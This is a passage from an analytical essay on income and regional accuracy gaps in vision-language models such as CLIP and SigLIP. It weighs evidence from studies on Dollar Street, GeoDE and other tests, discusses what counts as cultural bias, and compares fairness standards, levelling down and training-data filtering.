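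Among captions that gave a location, 48.0% pointed to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. Language makes a large difference. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

In Re-LAION, a country's share of the captions correlated at 0.84 with its total GDP, but at only 0.22 with its GDP per person. Basu and colleagues take the first figure to mean that wealthier countries appear more often, but the second suggests that the size of a country's economy matters much more than how rich its people are. Neither figure measures how many pictures come from poor homes, because the captions don't record household income and a picture from India may show a villa in Mumbai.

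The evidence is weakest for the rooms and objects that Dollar Street shows. More than half of all captions gave no location, and neither did over 80% of those for kitchens, toilets and living rooms. The study also can't show what CLIP or SigLIP were trained on, because OpenAI and Google have not released the training data.

Basu and colleagues also measured how varied the pictures are, using a score that estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. In Re-LAION, pictures of one kind of thing from one country scored 9.2 on average. Kitchens and bedrooms scored lowest, at 4.6. Models trained on these pictures therefore learn from fairly similar kitchens and bedrooms, which would make an unusual kitchen harder to recognise. But the score is based on CLIP's image vectors, so it may miss differences that those vectors don't capture.

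Gustafson and colleagues reported that the number of training images per class in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with accuracy. This shows that rare classes were not the main problem, but it doesn't show whether the pictures within each class came mostly from rich homes.

### Changing the training data

In *No Filter*, Pouget and colleagues ran an experiment, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They trained SigLIP models that differed only in their training data. Each model processed 10 billion image-text pairs, so all used the same amount of computation. One version learned only from pairs with English text, which was the usual practice. A second learned from pairs in all languages, and a third from the same pairs after Google Translate had translated the text into English. The team trained each version three times from different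 random starting points to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

| Training texts | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 91.8% | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| All languages, untranslated | 48.8% | 92.0% | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated into English | 50.0% | 92.8% | 49.5% | 68.2% |

When models were trained on translated global data, the gap between the lowest and highest income groups on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 points to 27.4. All the models were tested on the same photographs with the same labels, so dim rooms and wrong labels can't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the choice of training data causes part of the gap.

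Training on translated data removed only 5.1 points, or 16%, of the 32.5-point gap between the richest and poorest groups, leaving most of it unexplained. Some of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy for the richest group, since the models trained on translated data did worse on photographs from North America and Europe. Even if all of the narrowing came from gains for the poorest group, that group's accuracy would have risen only from 29.9% to 35.0%, compared with 62.4% for the richest.

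Training data may cause more than 16% of the gap, because the experiment removed a language filter but did not add pictures of poor homes. People who live on $60 a month probably put few pictures of their kitchens on the web in any language. The remaining 27.4 points could therefore still come largely from the data, as well as from variety, difficult photographs and faulty labels.

The two versions with global data used the same images, so the difference between them shows the effect of translation. On Dollar Street, global data added only 0.3 points without translation and 1.4 with it. The test labels are in English, so a model can more easily use what it learned about stoves if the captions were translated into English than if they were left in the original language.

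Training on global data lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points, even with translation. A developer who judges models by ImageNet would therefore prefer the English-only version, which has the wider income gap. Pouget and colleagues avoided this loss by training a model on translated global data and then briefly on English pairs. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and was still better at landmarks. In a smaller experiment that also discarded low-quality pairs, global data lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points and raised Dollar Street accuracy by 2.2 points.

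More data of the same kind has not closed the gap either, as Google DeepMind's 2025 experiment with up to 100 billion image-text pairs showed.

Developers usually choose training data by keeping the image-caption pairs that match best according to an existing model. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues applied this filter to 128 million pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Because such models tend to work best in English, the filter kept mostly English pairs. When the team translated every caption into English before filtering, most of the pairs kept were originally in other languages.

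CLIP models trained on the new selection were 4.2 points more accurate on GeoDE on average, and 5.5 points on images from Africa, the largest gain of any region. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 31.6% to 32.9%. These models are much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP because they trained on far less data.

In a further test, the team kept the original selection of images and only replaced their captions with translations. Accuracy on GeoDE's worst region fell from 68.8% to 66.8%, whereas selecting images again after translation raised it to 70.9%. The improvement therefore came from training on different images, which supports the explanation based on unrepresentative data.

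However, the regional gap barely narrowed. Europe had the second-largest gain, which must have been at least about 3.9 points for the average gain to reach 4.2, so the gap between Africa and Europe shrank by at most about 1.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues found Africa's large gain unexpected because African languages make up only a small part of the training data. More varied pictures from anywhere may have helped the models recognize African objects.

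### Changing the question

A researcher can also change the text without changing the model. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea searched Dollar Street with phrases such as "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon". Their main model combined SigLIP's image encoder with a text encoder that covers 201 languages. They measured recall by R-precision, ranking photographs from all homes together. The table shows the change in recall, in points, for each income quartile compared with the plain English phrase.

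| Change to the phrase | Poor | Low-mid | Up-mid | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a poor country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
| Name a rich country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| Add words such as "a poor country" | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| Translate into another language | −2.2 | −4.9 | −7.8 | −7.5 |

Naming a poor country reversed the gap, raising recall to 31.2% in the poor quartile and lowering it to 21.9% in the rich quartile. However, average recall across the four quartiles fell by almost 10 points. Translating the phrase narrowed the gap between rich and poor by about 5 points, but only because recall fell more for the rich than for the poor.

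The effect also depended on the region named. For lower-income homes in Africa's poorest countries, naming an African country raised recall by 15.7 points, while naming a European one lowered it by 1.2 points. Nwatu and colleagues found that the new phrases retrieved pictures that the plain ones had missed, including ones of pit latrines and of leaves used as toilet paper.

Changing the phrase doesn't change the vector that the model computes for a photograph, so if "toilet from Burundi" can find a pit latrine, the model must already have learned something about what such toilets look like. The plain word "toilet" is evidently closer to the kind found in rich homes, probably because most training pictures captioned "toilet" show that kind. Part of the gap would then come from which version of an object the model associates most closely with the plain word, not from a complete failure to learn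 the other versions.

The word "Burundi" may instead raise the similarity score of every photograph of a poor-looking home, whatever object it shows. Toilets in poor homes would then move up the ranking past toilets in rich homes, even if the model were no better at telling a latrine from a shed. Searching each income quartile separately would distinguish the two explanations. If naming a country still raised recall among poor homes alone, it would be helping the model recognise the object; if not, it would only be helping the model find poor homes.

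## Whether an income or regional gap is a cultural bias

If the word "Burundi" helps a model find pit latrines, the model may have learned something about Burundi or only about poverty. The sixth premise, that the gap is cultural, depends on which one it learned. This is hard to settle because researchers use "cultural" to describe several abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

### Four questions about one photograph

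A researcher could ask a model four questions about a photograph of a woman sitting on a charpai in her courtyard in a Pakistani village.

| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object | What kind of furniture is she sitting on? | A bed |
| Knowing its local name or meaning | What do people there call it, and how do they use it? | A charpai, for sleeping and for seating guests |
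| Guessing the place | Which country is this? | Pakistan |
| Attributing traits | How hard-working is she? | The photograph doesn't show that |

A model that answers "a bed" has recognised the object, even if it has never learned the word "charpai". It could identify the country from Urdu lettering on a sack without identifying what the woman is sitting on. It could also answer the first three questions correctly and still describe her as lazy.

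Real models show similar splits between naming an object and identifying its country. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench*, a test of four small open models on 100 generated images, found that they placed Indian things in India 84% to 99.9% of the time on average, but often failed to name a veena, a tabla or butter chicken. By contrast, *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) found that models named dishes from Azerbaijan much more often than they identified the country, probably because Azerbaijan shares dishes such as plov with its neighbours.

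Accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE measures only the first ability. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, argue that even tests designed to measure cultural knowledge often check only whether models can name things. One such test pairs a picture of a Filipino rice cake with questions about what it is called and when people sell it, but not about who usually makes it or whether it has a religious meaning. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) adds that existing tests do not measure whether models understand how culture shapes what people think and feel.

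### What "cultural" could mean

Few researchers define "cultural". Pouget and colleagues use the word in the subtitle of *No Filter*, but they acknowledge that they offer no precise definition and mainly compare countries, regions and income groups.

Yadav and colleagues use a broad definition of culture from the humanities, which covers everything people learn from their society about how to live, including tools, customs, language and beliefs. Under this definition, there is a strong case for calling the gap cultural. A charpai, or rope bed, is a tool, and sleeping on one is a custom. Poverty limits what a family can buy but doesn't determine whether they sleep on a rope bed, in a hammock or on a mat. A model that recognises only the beds sold in furniture shops has learned one society's way of sleeping better than another's.

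The case against calling these gaps cultural starts with Dollar Street itself. Gapminder built the site to show that homes at the same income level look alike across countries, and that much of what visitors take for exotic custom is what people do when they have little money. A family that cooks over a fire in Burundi has a kitchen much like that of an equally poor family in Asia. If a model misidentifies things in both kitchens for the same reason, that reason isn't Burundian culture. The broad definition of culture also covers too much, because if every tool is cultural, so is every error about a tool, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of gap from another.

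It would be more useful to call a gap cultural only if it remains between groups with similar incomes and comes from differences in what they have learned to make, use or value. The income gap on Dollar Street doesn't meet this standard. The 2019 services did better on richer homes even within India, and GPT-4V's gap between countries was no longer significant once the analysis included family income. Neither result rules culture out, since rich and poor Indians may also differ in religion, language and region. GeoDE's regional gap is a better candidate, because CLIP did worse on East Asia than on Southeast Asia although the East Asian countries are richer. But nobody has shown that this difference comes from customs rather than from the particular objects or photographs.

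Ananthram and colleagues tested one possible cultural cause by building versions of the same generative model on different language models. They concluded that a lack of linguistic diversity in the text used to train those language models is one source of Western bias. Their evidence from Dollar Street is weak. With English questions, using a language model trained on much more Chinese text reduced the ratio of Western to East Asian accuracy from 1.13 to 1.07, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Accuracy also fell in both groups, from 81.2% to 75.7% on the Western photographs and from 72.1% to 70.5% on the East Asian ones.

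Most of these studies also use countries to stand for cultures. Kadiyala and colleagues defend this as a "practical proxy". It is practical because photographs often come with a location and not with a culture label. But a country can contain many cultures, and a culture can span several countries. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of everyday knowledge, scored models separately on Indonesia and its province West Java. Models answered 73.5% of the picture questions correctly for Indonesia and 59.3% for West Java, a 14-point difference that the national figure alone would not show.

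Things that several countries share raise the opposite problem. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* describes a "neighborhood effect", in which models attribute objects from less represented countries to better-known neighbours with similar cultures. Some of these answers are clearly wrong, but when people cook a dish on both sides of a border, an answer key that lists only one country may be wrong too.

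### Guessing the place

Kadiyala and colleagues tested six models on Country211, which has 100 test photographs from each of 211 countries. When the models could answer freely, they named the correct country for 49.1% of the photographs from South Asia, 41.9% from North America, 30.9% from Western Europe and 11.8% from Central Africa. The team concludes that the bias does not consistently favour the West. However, the regional scores are hard to compare because countries with many similar neighbours are harder to tell apart, and the team acknowledges that some photographs would puzzle even someone from the country.

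Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World*, used 1,200 street views from 111 cities and compared 20 developed cities with 40 developing ones. On average, four models named the right city for 48.8% of the street views from developed cities and 41.7% of those from developing ones, a gap of 7.1 points. The abstract gives a gap of 12.5 points, but in the full results that is the gap for LLaVA, the weakest model. The gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.8 points.

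Even the 7.1-point gap may reflect city size rather than wealth. The team counted a city as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, and large cities have more millionaires partly because they have more people. Cities with over 10 million inhabitants scored 13.9 points higher than smaller ones, about twice the wealth gap. The models also seem to default to famous cities. Lagos accounted for a tenth of the Nigerian street views, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 44% of them, which raises the score for Lagos and lowers the scores for all other Nigerian cities.

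Success at this task does not necessarily require knowledge of culture either. Huang and colleagues told the models to consider signs, shops and buildings, but also the position of the sun, the vegetation and the natural scenery.

On Dollar Street, income is another possible clue to a home's region. Suppose a model could detect only a home's income bucket, and answered "Africa" for every low-income home, "Asia" for every medium one and "Europe" for every high one. It would be right about 37 + 111 + 17 = 165 of the 289 homes that Goyal and colleagues counted, or 57%, compared with 51% for always answering "Asia". Its balanced accuracy would be 46%, compared with 25% for always giving the same answer. A model can therefore appear to recognize African homes when it only associates Africa with poverty. Huang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in individual errors, such as GPT-4o placing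 modern street scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice.

Pouget and colleagues proposed location guessing as a measure of cultural diversity. They train a simple classifier on the image encoder's vectors for up to 25 photographs from each country, then use it to predict the country of new photographs. The table compares accuracy on this task with zero-shot accuracy at naming objects for the SigLIP models from their training-data experiment.

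| Training texts | Objects, Dollar Street | Country, Dollar Street | Objects, GeoDE | Country, GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 24.4% | 91.8% | 23.2% |
| All languages, untranslated | 48.8% | 30.1% | 92.0% | 37.1% |
| All languages, translated into English | 50.0% | 29.2% | 92.8% | 36.5% |

With untranslated global data, the models became 13.9 points better at guessing the country of GeoDE's photographs and 0.2 points better at naming the objects in them. GeoDE leaves little room for improvement in naming, but the pattern was similar (5.7 points against 0.3) on Dollar Street, which leaves plenty. The image encoder clearly learned something about places from the global data, but this barely helped it to name objects.

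Low accuracy at guessing locations may not be a harm. In Huang and colleagues' study, university students named the right country for 9.5% of a sample of the street views, and Gemini did so for 83.7%. GPT-4o also named the right city for 93% of the team's own unpublished photographs of Shanghai and all of those from Bangkok. People who post pictures from home may well prefer that strangers can't work out where they were taken, so a model that fails in small Nigerian cities gives their residents some privacy. A wrong guess matters if the model acts on it, for instance by giving advice based on another country's laws, but the person asking can usually say where they are. Location accuracy is more useful for studying what an image encoder has learned than for measuring how well a model serves people.

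### Questions about cultural knowledge

Other researchers ask models about customs directly. *GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, starts from 728 traditions on UNESCO's lists of intangible heritage, such as a Japanese technique for making silk cloth. GPT-4o wrote questions about pictures of these traditions, and 18 annotators from all six of UNESCO's world regions checked the questions, leaving 2,233.

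The largest open models correctly answered 24.0% of the questions about Western Europe and North America and 9.3% of those about Sub-Saharan Africa, a gap of 14.7 points and the widest in the study. Scores were low everywhere, partly because an answer counted only if it began with the expected words. More lenient marking by GPT-4o raised the scores, but the regional pattern was the same. The gaps mostly disappeared in easier tasks, such as choosing a tradition's region of origin from a short list.

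*GIMMICK* provides better evidence about cultural knowledge than a Dollar Street score, because its questions are about traditions rather than household objects. But its regions are harder to compare. Dollar Street has photographs of stoves from every continent, so a researcher can weight the topics equally, whereas a Japanese silk technique has no exact counterpart in Mali. If UNESCO's African entries are more obscure, or the questions about them are harder, a model with no regional bias would still score lower on them. *GIMMICK* also doesn't record income, so its gap can't show what causes the gap on Dollar Street.

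Tan and colleagues partly avoid the problem of unequal questions by using the same 313 question templates for 16 regions. They test each fact in three formats, each with four options. The first names a region and asks, for example, which food people eat there. The second names the food and asks for the region. The third replaces the name of the food with a picture. The table shows the models' average accuracy for some of the regions.

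| Region | Choose the item (text) | Choose the region (text) | Choose the region (picture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

Reversing the question widened the gap between the United States and North Korea from 15 points to 42, although both versions tested the same facts. Tan and colleagues suggest that models choose a well-known region when they are unsure. If so, part of the high score for the United States comes from lucky guesses, as it does for Lagos. The first format better measures what the models know because "the United States" is not among the answers.

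The pictures may also contain clues to the region. Gemini generated all 4,916 of them from prompts that included the region, so a picture of an Algerian dish may show a table setting that Gemini associates with Algeria. Such clues could explain some of the rise in average accuracy from 52% with text to 70% with pictures. Models scored about the same on a comparison set of real photographs, but people had chosen those photographs, possibly because they looked typical.

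### Changing only the person or the setting

Two homes in the Dollar Street dataset differ in income, country, light, furniture and much else, so a lower score for one doesn't show which difference caused it. In a controlled pair, the researcher changes one thing in a picture and leaves the rest alone. If the model's answer also changes consistently across many such pairs, the edit caused the change.

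MixCuBe, by Kim and colleagues, is a set of about 2,500 pictures of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They used an image generator to replace the person in each original with someone who looked African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. They then asked three models to name the culture that the food, festival or clothing came from. The correct answer doesn't depend on the person in the picture.

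Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points after the edits. Some of this drop could come from flaws in the edited pictures, or from models having seen the originals in training. The study provides a rough check on both, because accuracy fell by only 2.0 points when the new person resembled most people in the country, even though those pictures were just as new to the model. The change in apparent ethnicity therefore probably accounts for the remaining 5 to 6 points. The check is imperfect because a generator that changes a face less may also do less damage to the rest of the picture.

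The drops were mostly below 15 points for Britain and the United States, but reached 58 points for GPT-4o in the less represented cultures. The 58-point drop is the largest of 180 comparisons (three models, five countries, three categories and four ethnicities), each based on perhaps 33 pictures, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

These drops may reflect poor recognition of the dishes rather than prejudice about who eats what. If a model identifies a dish as a Cornish pasty with high confidence, the face of the person eating it adds no useful information. If the model gives two countries similar probabilities, the face is weak but real evidence, because people often eat the food of the place they live in. A model that recognized few Azerbaijani dishes and used every clue sensibly would therefore also change its answer more often for Azerbaijan. InternVL changed its answers least,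 partly because it was right less than 20% of the time in some categories and had little accuracy to lose.

*Cultural counterfactuals*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the reverse experiment, which keeps the person and changes the background to test whether models attribute different traits to the same person in different places.

| Background | Versions of each picture | Sets | Images |
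|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Home with low, middle or high income | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

The researchers collected more than nine million responses from five families of open models. One test asked for a number, such as a suitable salary for the person. For each background c, they calculated the average deviation:

D(c) = average over all sets s of [mean answer in set s − answer for background c in set s]

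If a model suggested salaries of $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 for the same man in a poor, an ordinary and a rich home, the deviations would be $10,000, 0 and −$10,000. A model that ignored the background would have deviations of 0. Thoughtworks found that backgrounds shifted the suggested salaries and rents, but the direction varied by model. Toxic answers were concentrated on certain religions and low-income homes.

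Accuracy scores on Dollar Street don't measure bias in how a model describes people, since a model could name every object in a poor kitchen and still write insults about the person standing in it. Whether a model's lower estimate of a rent or salary is biased depends on which it is estimating. A lower rent for a flat in a poor neighbourhood may be correct, but a lower salary for the same man when he is pictured there is much harder to defend.

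Thoughtworks removed any edited picture whose background a Qwen model couldn't identify once the person was cut out. This keeps the test clear, but it leaves mainly homes that look poor or rich to a model and excludes the unusual homes that models have trouble recognizing in Dollar Street. If the poor homes also come mostly from different countries than the rich ones, changing the background's income also changes its region. Neither set of pictures tests household objects. To find out whether a clay stove or the dark kitchen around it causes an error, a researcher would have to put the same clay stove in a rich kitchen and a steel stove in the poor one.

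Models also attribute traits to people without seeing any picture. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) gave six models that choose from a fixed list of answers the coordinates or names of 2,000 places around the world, and asked them to rate the residents' attractiveness, intelligence, likability, morality and work ethic. All six gave lower ratings to poorer places on all five traits, which a better image encoder would not fix.

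### Whether the tests rank models alike

If these tests all measured the same cultural bias, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. No study here gave the same models all of the tests, but several allow a partial comparison.

In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, translated global data gave the best results for naming objects, and untranslated data gave the best results for guessing countries. English-only data gave the worst results on both tasks.

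*BLEnD-Vis* provides the closest comparison, because its second and third formats use the same question but the second names the item and the third shows it. Across the 12 models with published scores, the Spearman correlation between the two formats is only about 0.59. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from tenth with text to third with pictures, while PaliGemma 2 fell from fifth to tenth. Since replacing a word with a picture can reorder the models this much, a ranking on Dollar Street is unlikely to predict one on heritage questions or controlled pairs.

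A more accurate model can still have less fair errors. On everyday photographs, the open models that Wongso and colleagues tested were more accurate than an older model trained for the task (about 60% or more, against 50%), but their mistakes were more concentrated in particular parts of the world.

The tests agree somewhat more about regions, at least about where models score lowest. Models do worst on Africa in GeoDE, *GIMMICK* and Huang and colleagues' street views, and they do badly on Central Africa in Country211. The tests differ on where models score highest, with Europe first in GeoDE, South Asia ahead of North America in Country211, and China first in the picture questions of *BLEnD-Vis*. The common pattern therefore looks more like a lack of knowledge about places that seldom appear in training data, and "Western bias" is a poor name for it.

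## What fair recognition would require

A gap is unfair only if somebody has a claim to better recognition than they get, whatever the gap's cause, cultural or not. Researchers often skip this seventh premise and treat a difference in accuracy as unfair in itself. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. They argue that seemingly technical disputes about fairness formulas are often disputes about values.

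### Five standards and two models

At least five standards could apply to a model that names household objects:

- Equal accuracy: the model gets the same share of photographs right in every group.
- Equal recall per object: it finds the same share of the stoves in poor and rich homes, the same share of the beds, and so on.
- A minimum level: accuracy in every group reaches a set floor, and differences above the floor don't matter.
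- The best result for the worst-off group: of the available models, the developer picks the one with the highest accuracy in its lowest-scoring group.
- Least harm: the developer weights each error by the harm it does and picks the model with the lowest total.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 photographs from poor homes and 100 from rich ones. Each photograph shows either medicines or chairs, and the percentages are the share of photographs in which each model names the item correctly.

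| Object | Photographs, poor / rich | Model A, poor | Model A, rich | Model B, poor | Model B, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 60 / 20 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Chairs | 40 / 80 | 65% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| All | 100 / 100 | 80% | 80% | 83% | 91% |

The next table applies the five standards, with a floor of 75%. It assumes that a wrong answer about a medicine does ten times as much harm as one about a chair.

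| Standard | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy (gap between groups) | 0 points | 8 points | A |
| Equal recall per object (largest gap) | 15 points | 0 points | B |
| Minimum level of 75% | Passes | Passes | Either |
| Accuracy in the worst-off group | 80% | 83% | B |
| Total harm | 130 | 206 | A |

Model B makes 26 errors and model A makes 40, but model A does less harm because only 10 of its errors are about medicines, compared with 20 of model B's. Only model B would pass if the floor were 82%, and neither would pass if it were 85%.

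Two people who both want the best result for the worst-off group could still choose different models if one measures accuracy and the other measures harm. Model B gives the worst-off group higher accuracy. When results are measured by harm, poor homes are still the worst-off group under both models, but they suffer 74 units of harm with model A and 152 with model B, so model A is better.

### Why the usual criteria fit badly

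Computer scientists developed many fairness criteria for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. One of the best known is equalised odds:

P(approved | would repay, group g) is the same for every group g

P(approved | would not repay, group g) is the same for every group g

This assumes a yes-or-no decision about a person whose group is known, whereas naming an object means choosing among many labels. A researcher could treat each label as a separate yes-or-no decision, but 100 labels would produce 200 conditions, and the half that compare false-positive rates would reveal little. If every label had equally many photographs, a model that was wrong 40% of the time would wrongly apply an average label to only 0.4% of the photographs of other objects. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would do so for 0.1%. These rates look almost equal, although the first model makes four times as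 many errors.

The group also describes the home in the photograph, and the person using the model may live elsewhere. A journalist in London who searches an archive for kitchens in Burundi depends on how well the model recognises poor homes. A poor family may depend on it less than the scores suggest. If the model correctly names 60% of the things in the family's home and 90% of the packaged goods in a shop, and the family photographs equal numbers of each, its accuracy for them is 75%. If its accuracy for a rich family is 90% everywhere, the gap between the two families is 15 points, half the 30-point gap between their homes.

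Some fairness tools adjust the model's threshold separately for each group, which requires the developer to know the group. The developer of a photo app usually doesn't know a user's income. The developer could have the model estimate it from the picture, but *Bridging the Digital Divide* warns against discriminatory uses of models' ability to identify low-income homes.

A more flexible standard comes from Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They ask researchers to specify the benefit or harm at stake (b), the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it (s), and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference (d). The standard requires that

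F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of benefits or harms, and s and s′ are any two groups. People who are alike in the decisive factors should therefore have the same prospects, whatever their group.

For household photographs, income would presumably be arbitrary. It's harder to say whether darkness is decisive. If it is, a model meets the standard when it does equally badly on dark photographs from rich and poor homes. But a family's kitchen may be dark because they can't afford electric light, and then adjusting for darkness hides part of the disadvantage the researcher set out to measure. Truong and colleagues don't claim to settle such choices, but researchers who use their framework have to state them, whereas researchers can report a single accuracy gap without doing so.

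### Equality by making results worse

In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group could use the pools. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses this case to illustrate levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Equality is open to objection as a standard because it counts levelling down as an improvement, and by the same standard a model that guessed at random would do well, since it would have no income gap.

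The problem also occurs in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision made recall more equal by lowering average recall in every group.

Function labels are a good test case, because they narrowed the recall gap on Dollar Street but also lowered CLIP's overall recall. Whether that is an improvement depends on why equality matters:

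- A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake, and so could welcome the narrower gap even if recall fell in every home. Few philosophers hold this view.
- A pluralist values both equality and recall, and has to weigh one against the other.
- Someone who gives priority to the worse off counts a gain for poor homes as more important than an equal gain for rich ones. A loss for poor homes is still a loss.
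- Someone who cares about a minimum level asks whether recall in poor homes is now good enough, and ignores the gap.

Everyone except the strict egalitarian needs to know how recall changed for images from poor homes, and the size of the gap doesn't show that. For this reason, Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting only the difference between groups.

The phrases that combined topic and function are easier to defend, since they raised recall in the poorer quartiles and lowered it only slightly in the richer ones. Adding the name of a poor country to the phrase is harder to defend, since it raised recall by 9.7 points in the poor quartile but lowered it by a total of 48.4 points across the other three. This is an improvement overall only if a point of recall in the poor quartile counts about five times as much as a point in the others.

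These losses are not necessarily levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is cancer screening, where finding more cancers in one group doesn't require missing any in another. In a search, photographs compete for a fixed number of places, so a gain for poor homes may require a loss for rich ones. With function labels, however, overall recall fell, so some of the places lost by photographs from rich homes must have gone to photographs that the scoring counted as wrong, rather than to correct ones from poor homes.

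Another reply is that levelling down can put pressure on people to fix an inequality. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for rich homes. This is a reason to level down temporarily, but not to prefer a search method that finds fewer of the right photographs.

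Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. The developer sets a minimum for each group, such as a recall of 70%, so that worsening the better-off group's results never helps meet the standard. In their demonstration on census data, they adjusted each group's threshold to raise the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's level without changing the men's rate, though this somewhat reduced accuracy. Thresholds are less useful for naming objects, because a model that answers "stove" more often will correctly label more stoves but also mislabel more ovens. Raising recall for every object at once would probably take better training data.

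### Filtering training photographs

A similarity score can directly affect what a model is trained on when developers discard image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scores below a cut-off. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports cut-offs of 0.30 for the LAION-400M dataset and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. For DataComp, the cut-off was set to keep the top-scoring 30% of pairs, which made it 0.281 with the ViT-B/32 encoder.

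*Bridging the Digital Divide* used the same encoder on Dollar Street and found that it gave scores below 0.25 to about 75% of the images in the lowest income bin (the lowest of several income ranges, not the poor quartile). A cut-off of 0.25 would therefore discard about three-quarters of these images, and the cut-offs developers have used would discard even more.

A high cut-off would also discard many photographs from rich homes, so the comparison matters more than the 75%. The average similarity was 0.233 in the poor quartile and 0.256 in the rich one. If the scores in each quartile follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, which roughly fits the figure for the lowest bin, the filter would keep these shares:

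| Cut-off | Kept, poor quartile | Kept, rich quartile | Ratio, rich to poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29% | 58% | 2.0 |
| 0.281 | 5% | 20% | 3.7 |
| 0.30 | 1% | 7% | 5.6 |

A strict cut-off turns a small difference in average similarity, 0.023, into a large difference in a new model's training data. If a collection started with equal numbers of photographs from the two quartiles, a cut-off of 0.281 would reduce the poor quartile's share to about 21%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because captions on the web differ from phrases such as "This is a photo of a toilet".

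Hong and colleagues applied such a CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered web data and kept the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, English texts made up 35.5% before filtering, and 48% of them passed. This implies that English made up about 57% of what remained. Most of the web domains with the lowest pass rates were from non-Western countries. The team calls this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter often removed more of what was already scarce.

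Hong and colleagues did not measure household income, and they acknowledge that some groups' websites may simply have better captions, which a filter is meant to favor. Differences in how well people write captions can't explain the Dollar Street result, because every photograph gets the same kind of phrase. Wrong labels, such as "toilet paper" for a photograph of a leaf, can still explain part of it, and a filter would be right to discard those pairs. LAION's creators acknowledged in *LAION-5B* (2022) that filtering by similarity might make CLIP's existing biases worse.

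Top-1 accuracy would not reveal this problem. If a photograph of a stove has a similarity of 0.24 to "stove" and less to every other label, the model classifies it correctly but the filter discards it. Raw similarity is the right measure here because the filter acts on it directly, although it is a poor measure of recognition.

Keeping or discarding an image-caption pair is also a yes-or-no decision, so one of the usual fairness criteria suits it better than it suits naming objects. Under that criterion, a fair filter would keep the same share of correctly captioned photographs from poor homes as from rich ones. The people with the strongest complaint about an unfair filter are future users whose homes look like those it removed. The families in the photographs may not care, and some may prefer that pictures of their homes not be used for training.

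### Aids for blind users and photo search

An aid for blind users also needs to recognise household objects, but its users and the errors that matter are different. The relevant population is blind and low-vision people at every income, taking their own photographs. Dollar Street's pictures were taken by visiting photographers, who could check whether the object was in the frame. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) evaluates how image quality affects models' captions of products. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, argue that judging descriptions for these users requires a fundamentally different approach from the one used for ordinary scene descriptions.

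The most harmful error is probably a confident wrong answer that the user can't check. If misnaming a medicine does 10 units of harm and answering "I'm not sure" does 1, the aid should name the medicine only when the probability p that the name is right is above 90%. Below that, the expected harm of naming it, 10 × (1 − p), is greater than 1. Two models might each have 80% accuracy on 100 medicines. If one answers "I'm not sure" for the other 20, it does 20 units of harm, while a model that misnames all 20 does 200. An income gap in accuracy therefore can't show whether blind people in poor homes face more danger or only get less help.

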